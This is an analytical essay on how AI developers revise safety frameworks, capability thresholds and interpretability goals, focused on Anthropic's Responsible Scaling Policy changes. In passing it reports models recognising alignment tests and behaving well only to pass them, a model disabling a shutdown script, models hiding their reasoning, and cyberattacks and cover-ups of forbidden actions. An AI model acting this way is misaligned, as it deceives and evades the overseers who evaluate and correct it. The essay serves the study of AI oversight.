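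The two rejected papers from the failed research projects are good evidence against the claim that AI can already do research alone, but much weaker evidence that a company couldn't automate its research with the same models. Two-thirds of the co-authors whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand thought that a failed run might be the fault of the supporting software. The team tried two setups, while a company that wants to automate its research can try hundreds.

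## Changing the level of risk that calls for action

A company that cannot prove a model lacks a dangerous ability can still promise to guard against it. Most leading AI developers have published such promises in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The promises usually have an if-then form. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company will block such requests and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft before releasing the model.

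The company can weaken this promise by raising the capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, so that the promise covers fewer models. It can also settle for weaker safeguards or allow itself to release the model without them. Companies revise safety frameworks because models do more than they expected while the tests and safeguards have fallen behind, whereas they usually revise their goals for a robot or a car because the machine does less than they hoped.

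### The commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level they had reached. Anthropic added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

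In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how an exception to the commitment widened. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

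Anthropic changed thresholds and safeguards too. In 2023, it required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. From October 2024, it required only more testing and faster preparation for a model with the same ability. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

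On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the model weights. Later that month it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting around its filters, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the company still met a standard it had just relaxed. A claim that a model has "ASL-3 security" doesn't cover theft by those employees.

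That same version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the consequences in the most detail. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the gap was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until it met the security standard.

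### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now has two lists of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to have whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. But Anthropic moved protection against theft by state-level attackers, roughly what the RAND Corporation calls Security Level 4 (SL4), to the industry list. It also dropped the commitment to pause.

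The changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now at version 3.4 (2026), are easiest to see in the part about AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic worries that such systems could speed up AI progress so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Two: a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher; a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress | One, met in either of two ways: models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of AI |
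| Security | Against non-state thieves at the lower threshold, and at least against states at the higher | Ambitious security research; protection against states is a recommendation to the industry |
| Argument | A case that Anthropic has reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level | Published risk reports, with outside review |
| If safeguards are missing | Equivalent interim protection, or withdrawal of the model and a pause in training | Delay in two competitive situations; otherwise Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |

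Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model that capable has contained the risk, and it will then delay until its own safeguards are as good. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

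In exchange, Anthropic began publishing a risk report and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The risk report comes out every three to six months. It covers the models Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The roadmap is a list of dated goals that Anthropic grades in public but does not treat as binding.

### Anthropic's reasons

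One reason Anthropic (2026) gave on the day of the change was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

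Tests of research ability had the same problem. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. Ambiguity is a good reason to look for a better threshold but a poor reason to remove the consequence of crossing it, because the 2025 policy already had a rule for doubtful cases. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model needing full tests was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it.

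Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. This argument depends on how much a pause would raise the risk from the other developers. Suppose the careful developer's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and everyone else's carry 3%. A pause would remove the 1%, so it would reduce the total risk if the others' risk rose to 3.5%, but increase it if theirs rose to 5%.

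Nobody has measured these numbers. But the more dangerous a developer's own models are, the more risk its pause removes, so the argument is weakest for a company with a clear lead. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it still promises to delay when it has such a lead.

Anthropic also argued that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Nine months earlier, in May 2025, it had written that its required safeguards, including protection against state-level theft, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It may have learned a lot about security in between. As evidence, it cited a RAND report that calls SL5, protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations, "currently not possible". But the standard that moved to the industry list was SL4, which is lower, so the report supports the argument less than it seems to.

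Williams and Freund report a better argument. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force Anthropic to spend heavily or stop, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A policy that makes it easier to admit a danger may produce more honest reports, which is a gain if somebody acts on them.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the footnote, or dropped it and explained why. They think the last option was best, because the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They also think Anthropic would probably never have paused.

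They still have several complaints. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Without giving up much, it could have promised a minimum level of investment in safety, or required its board to approve the release of its most capable models. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending a release will also attract less attention than a pause. And other companies might copy the retreat without the extra reporting.

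Other critics say Anthropic broke a promise, and they have a good deal of evidence. The company put the commitment in bold type in 2023 and advertised it to a government. As late as May 2025, it described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund agree that many people took the commitment as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

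In Anthropic's defence, the policy allowed amendments from the start, and the footnote was public. By its own account, the company never reached the point of having to pause, so it removed the rule without having broken it. But a commitment that a company can cancel shortly before it becomes hard to keep protects people only while it is easy to keep. The critics are right that Anthropic disappointed an expectation it had encouraged, even though the text allowed the change.

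The change was mostly an open revision, since Anthropic announced, dated and explained it, and the old versions are still on its website. Anthropic was less open about removing nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's list of risks. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the new text.

### Reading new reports against old thresholds

Suppose a company measures a dangerous ability on a scale from 0 to 100 and raises its threshold from 50 to 80. An old report that a model was below 50 still shows that it is below 80, but a model newly reported as below 80 might be at 75, where the old policy would have required stronger safeguards. A reader who finds "below the threshold" in both reports could easily think the models are equally harmless.

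A finding that a model is below Anthropic's old entry-level threshold for AI research doesn't establish that it is below the new one, because the two measure different things. The old threshold concerned whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job. A change in the overall pace of progress can also meet the new one. Models that can't do any researcher's whole job could still double that pace, for instance by writing the code for thousands of experiments while people choose which to run. Anthropic also no longer has to report on the old threshold, so a new report need not show whether a model has passed it.

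The new threshold has also changed. In February 2026 it was two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in a single year. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July it changed the comparison to both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help, and added that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

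The choice of baseline matters a lot because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress brings three times the computing and three times the efficiency, or nine times the effective computing. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, which multiplies effective computing by 9 × 9, or 81. If the fastest sustained pace had been 15 times a year instead, doubling it would mean 225 times. Anthropic explained the July change publicly and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", but outsiders have very little to compare when there have been three wordings in five months.

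If a company instead removes the consequence, by dropping its promise not to release a dangerous model without safeguards, a release is no longer evidence that the safeguards exist, and outsiders have to examine the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's footnote about competitors had already weakened that evidence. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons, so a biosecurity official can rely on them as far as tests of those protections justify. But the official can't assume that a more dangerous model will come with stronger protections.

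### Anthropic reaches its threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress at less than double, the level set by the rewritten threshold. METR reviewed a private version, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, 1.97 would mean growth of about 76 times in a year instead of 81, a difference probably too small to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

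On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast is prudent because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is already finished.

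Anthropic disclosed this less openly than its policy change in February. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, so the public can't check the decision that rests on them.

Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and get an outside review of its risk reports. These steps are useful, and Anthropic is making progress. It launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company met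 a goal for finding holes in its biological-weapons filters. It used an automated system, which it compared with the efforts of outside bug hunters. But a company can meet every 2026 requirement and still be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its model.

On November 30, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This was close to what the company had stopped promising to do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers must slow down.

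The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product without a rule forcing it to. It is weaker protection than the old commitment, because Anthropic chose when to start it and can end it at any time. It also applies to general release, while the danger from automated research comes largely from models that a company uses internally, so it doesn't slow that research unless the company also limits its own use.

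### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same if-then form. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, graded models from low to critical risk and allowed the company to deploy only those that scored medium or below after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the grades with two thresholds. A model with "high" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a critical model until it had specified the safeguards it would need. As written, this is a firmer consequence than any in Anthropic's current policy.

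But OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework and left it to other policies. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The announcement would at least make the change an open revision.

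Google DeepMind treated some safeguards as a matter for the industry before Anthropic did. In February 2025 it recommended certain protections to all developers and wrote that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models advanced enough to speed up AI research.

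The companies' reports are hard to compare even when they cover the same danger. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal pace. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set its critical threshold at fully automated research. It would recognise this from either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months. Google DeepMind wrote of progress "substantially" faster than historical rates but gave no number. A company whose pace of progress had tripled would exceed Anthropic's threshold but could be well below OpenAI's critical threshold. If OpenAI reported that it was below its critical threshold and Anthropic reported that it had met its own, a reader might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models were less capable.

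### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In each of these frameworks, the company that builds the model also decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West would leave that decision to legislatures and regulators. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and public institutions should decide which to accept. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts made that decision themselves.

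Starr did suggest numbers for nuclear power. Khlaaf and West quote his recommendation that it should expose a person to at most a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, about the level of routine risks that people already accept. He proposed a design target of one in 100 million, a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. (The quotation also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people per year, which is ten times higher.) In a country of 330 million people, the upper limit would allow 33,000 deaths a year and the design target about three.

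An individual limit like this isn't enough for disasters. Suppose an AI model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills one person in 100. Each person's added risk is one in a million per year, a hundredth of Starr's upper limit, but the pandemic would kill about 80 million people. Engineers therefore also limit societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. Khlaaf and West argue that democracies have used a mix of individual and societal limits, and that AI developers who cite an arms race or extinction give too much weight to the societal kind. The example suggests that individual limits alone would be too lax for the dangers these frameworks cover, although Khlaaf and West regard many of those dangers as speculative.

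In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its own limit, a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. In defence, the Pentagon standard MIL-STD-882 sorts hazards by severity and probability, and senior officials must personally accept the highest risks. Those officials answer to elected leaders, but they also work for the department that wants the weapon, so defence is a weaker example of independent limits than nuclear power.

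Khlaaf and West also accuse AI developers of borrowing engineering terms and weakening their meaning. In computer security, for example, a red-teaming exercise stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term for probing a model to see if it produces harmful answers, which Khlaaf and West consider closer to a stress test. They make a similar complaint about "affirmative cases", the kind of argument Anthropic promised in 2025. Such a case might claim that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability. A military buyer who hears a familiar term might assume that the system has met the standard the term usually implies.

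People who write AI safety cases have some good replies. Buhl and colleagues separate the objective of a safety case from the argument, as Khlaaf and West want, so a legislature could set the objective and leave the argument to the developer. Anthropic now also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are good enough, which is close to Starr's division of labour. The two sides disagree mainly about what companies should do until such bodies exist, and Khlaaf and West would not let companies set the limit in the meantime.

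Putting a number on the risk is harder. By the rule of three, demonstrating from experience alone that an AI catastrophe happens less than once in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without one. Nuclear engineers can't wait that long either, so they estimate risk by combining the failure rates of parts they can test, such as pumps and valves. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model. A safety-case writer could fairly say that a precise figure would be made up, and Khlaaf and West could fairly answer that difficulty in measuring a risk doesn't justify accepting more of it.

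The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case, with eight numbered claims, supporting claims beneath several of them, and a list of limitations. But it states its main claims in words where a reactor's safety case would use numbers. For example, one main claim is that severe hidden misalignment (unnoticed harmful goals that affect a model's behaviour everywhere) is "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, drawn from earlier models, experiments and tests, the report rates it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

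Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at even and four pieces of evidence each divide them by three. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four could fail for the same reason, such as models behaving well whenever they recognise a test, they count as one piece of evidence and the probability is 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If the report gave numbers like these, a reviewer could see how much the conclusion depends on how often models recognise tests.

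So Khlaaf and West are too dismissive of safety cases for AI but largely right about who should set the acceptable level of risk. In 2026 Anthropic wrote its AI-research threshold, revised it twice, judged whether it had been met and decided what would follow. Laws in several places now require companies to publish their frameworks, but mostly let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Public institutions have a worse record on nuclear power than Khlaaf and West suggest, however. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its numerical goals almost 30 years after the first American commercial reactor started up, and seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

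## Safety research programs that fall short of their own goals

Some assurances about future AI depend on unfinished research. For example, a company might expect to release a very powerful model safely because it thinks its researchers will by then be able to look inside the model and check for harmful goals. If the researchers settle for a more modest aim, there is less reason to expect a safe release, even if no existing product has become more dangerous.

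Suppose the hospital robot's makers plan to send it into intensive care once they have invented a sensor that recognises oxygen tubes, but they give up on the sensor and build a softer bumper instead. The 30,000 test trips provide as much evidence as before, because they never involved the sensor. But the hospital no longer has a reason to think the robot will be safe in intensive care, and it may not realise this if the makers announce only the bumper.

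### The aim of a full account

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Developers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed for a full account of a model's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method as breaking a model into understandable components, then working out how they interact.

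The first obstacle was that most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To separate these concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activity as a combination of "features" that each stand for one idea. They then traced how features affect each other. For example, when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps to activate "Austin".

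In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei compared the field's ultimate goal to a brain scan that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults in a model. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, perhaps 3% of the total, since he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He still set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that such scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and released its most capable models, so an assurance about future models now depended on this research.

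The essay gives a second, slower timetable, in which Amodei would "bet strongly" on a true brain scan for AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, the powerful systems could arrive several years before the scan. He called this a race, which was why he wanted export controls to buy time and more money for the research.

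The 2027 goal is also hard to test, because nobody can tell whether a tool finds most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Researchers can plant problems so that they know the number. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden problem and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools. But if a tool found eight of ten planted problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so even that result wouldn't show that it finds most of them. Problems that arise by accident in training may also be harder to find than planted ones.

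A tool that explains only part of a model can reveal a fault, but ruling out faults requires a nearly complete account of the model. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden harmful goal, and a scan for such goals never raises a false alarm. If the scan detects them 99% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If it detects them half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 5%. In either case, the company could truthfully report that it had scanned the model and found nothing.

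### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where partial understanding is enough (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models acting as agents. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already said in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", according to Wiblin's summary.

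The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score mattered, since the error never came close to zero. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but when they tested this, it mostly didn't. Simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows anything about a person it has been asked about. The team decided that this didn't justify the field's level of investment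 and cut back its own work on them.

Nanda and colleagues' best example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts, one that suggested a test and one that didn't, and subtracted the difference while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. This method only partly removed the effect of test recognition, so 8% may also be too low. Crude as it was, it showed that the 0% result, which would have made a very attractive safety claim, was false.

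The strongest defence of the change is that researchers ought to drop unpromising work early. A research program that never abandons anything is probably not checking its results. Nanda's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and recommends extending an exploration at most once. By that standard, it spent too long on sparse autoencoders. An early test would also have cost far less than the $62 million that MD Anderson spent on its cancer adviser.

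Critics answer that short tests reward the wrong research, because important discoveries often come from curiosity and scientists can rarely say at the start what a discovery will be for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay attacking the new approach, argues that it lets work survive by beating simple methods on some metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The criticism has some merit. A test can include only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers know how to produce or recognise, and a full account of the model was attractive because it might have revealed other kinds. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and give the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly even though it catches only models that openly admit to lying.

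The old aim may also be more achievable than DeepMind thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He revisited an early image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He reports that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, it removes one large obstacle, though researchers who understand most of a model's neurons may still not know what the model will do.

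DeepMind's decision looks sound on the evidence it had. The team called reverse-engineering one bet among several and didn't claim to have shown that the ambitious goal was impossible. But deciding whether to keep funding a line of research doesn't settle whether to keep relying on it, and even a good funding decision can leave people with an assurance that nobody is working to make true.

### What Anthropic's newer tools do

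Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026, after making it gradually over the previous year. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better.

One reason for the hurry is that reading a model's written reasoning, the easiest way to check it, is becoming less dependable. DeepMind researchers used this method to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more, and once they clarified this in the prompt, it always complied. But according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported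 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain past incidents, including its models' cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the main text-producing tool, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the second is trained to recreate the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train the pair together, rewarding them when the recreated numbers are close to the originals. In principle, a description that leaves out something important makes the numbers harder to recreate.

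Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

The method's weakness is that it rewards descriptions for helping the second copy recreate the numbers, whether or not they are true. Training could therefore produce a phrase that the second copy decodes correctly but that misleads a human reader. The critical essay warns that the first copy can "hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor" and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they don't train explicitly for faithfulness, but they found that the descriptions still became more informative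 during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. An alarming description is therefore a good reason to investigate, but researchers can conclude little from a reassuring one.

Another Anthropic tool of this kind is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. The original averaged over many positions in a text, including some that added only noise. The new version discards much of that noise and more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

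Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Suppose such a monitor misses half of all harmful actions. If it runs behind another check that misses 10 in 100, and the two fail independently, 5 in 100 get past both. Without the other check, 50 in 100 get through. The monitor would be useful as a second check but reckless to rely on alone, so the team's statement about its role matters as much as any accuracy figure.

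### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set a larger goal with a firmer deadline in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike. The team was to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within four years. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution and said that one would have to include evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. It promised to give this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" over four years (Fortune, 2024).

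The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

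OpenAI's 20% pledge was so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. It could have meant a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power in each of the four years, or a four-year total that could be delivered mostly in the last year. The words "to date" also tied the amount to what OpenAI had in 2023. If its computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be about 0.25% of the total by the end of the fourth year. Many people who heard "20%" probably imagined a fifth of whatever OpenAI had in any given year.

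That summer Altman repeated the pledge in a post on X but quietly changed what it covered. He wrote that, as OpenAI had said the previous July, it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The original 20% was for controlling superintelligence. Safety efforts across a company can include filters that stop a chatbot from swearing, so a company could keep the new promise without using any computing resources on controlling superintelligence. The new pledge may have been larger in one respect, since it dropped the words "to date".

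Some of the team's research continued after the team ended. Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) examined whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with superintelligence. They trained GPT-4 on imperfect labels from a much weaker model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, with an adjusted training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own best. Leike later led similar work at Anthropic, but the deadline for solving alignment was OpenAI's, and the company set no new one when it broke up the team. The original four years end in July 2027. OpenAI also has a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This partly resembles the old plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher first, but it includes no promise that alignment will be solved.

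### A proof that states its limits

A safety claim can also be narrow from the start. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Proving properties of software used to take years of expert work, and the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

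One of the proofs concerns a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, the proof is far stronger than a test record because it covers every possible input. If the limit were 16 bytes, there would be about 3.4 × 10^38 inputs of that length, and a computer testing a billion a second would need around 10^22 years to try them all.

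Each phrase in the claim also leaves something out.

| Part of the claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Single-threaded | Errors that arise when two threads change the same memory at once |
| Test programs built from the library | Other programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't |
| Cannot crash with a memory error | Wrong answers, leaked passwords and other faults |
| Any input up to a set size | Longer inputs |

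The size limit is serious because a classic memory error occurs when an input is longer than the programmer expected. But a programmer who knows the limit can have the software reject anything longer. Like any proof about software, this one also depends on the chip working as designed and on a correct mathematical definition of "memory error".

Claude proved certain properties of 123 libraries, which does not establish that the libraries are secure. The proofs cover only the programs Claude examined and show nothing about Claude's own goals, so they do not fill the gap that interpretability left. Nobody has defined a deceptive thought as exactly as engineers can define a memory error.

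### Whether anyone restated the assurance

The research programs differ more in what their organisations told the people who had relied on them than in how far they fell short.

| Program | How the goal changed | Assurance that depended on it | Restated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind interpretability | A public post with reasons and failed predictions | Researchers could rule out hidden deception by understanding the whole model | Yes |
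| Anthropic interpretability | A public post after a year of gradual change | Scans would help to clear the most capable models for release | In part |
| OpenAI Superalignment | OpenAI broke up the team after its leaders left | A solution by mid-2027, backed by a fifth of the 2023 computing | Only the computing pledge, in different terms |

DeepMind's team handled its change of goals best, because anyone who had relied on the earlier assurance can see that it no longer holds. Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he has since argued publicly against that view. In his talk, he describes the old hope that researchers could "say for sure there's no deception" as narrow, and says that interpretability will not solve safety by itself.

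Anthropic's team was open about its new priorities and the limits of its tools. Its warning about the primary line of defense corrects part of what a reader might have taken from Amodei's essay. But the essay set a target for the company, and readers could easily miss a correction to it in a research team's update. Anthropic already has a better format in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it archives each completed or substantially changed goal with its original wording and target date. An entry for interpretability could include the 2027 target as first worded, the share of planted faults that the current tools find, and whatever will now do the job intended for the scans when the company decides whether to release its next model.

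## Rules and practices that tie a claim to its criterion

Anthropic archives the old wording of its roadmap goals voluntarily and could stop. Medicine and product law have rules that depend less on goodwill. Some require an organisation to record its success criterion before it has results, so that outsiders can spot a later change. Others require it to prove a safety claim again after it changes the product. Since January 2026, a California law has also required large AI developers to publish and justify changes to their safety frameworks.

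### Registering outcomes before a trial

A clinical trial can measure dozens of things, such as deaths, days in hospital and pain after six weeks. Researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the results can choose one that improved by luck, as an AI company can with its benchmarks. To prevent this, researchers list the trial's outcomes in a public, time-stamped registry before it starts, including when they will measure each one. They can change the outcomes later, but under CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials, they should declare the change and give reasons.

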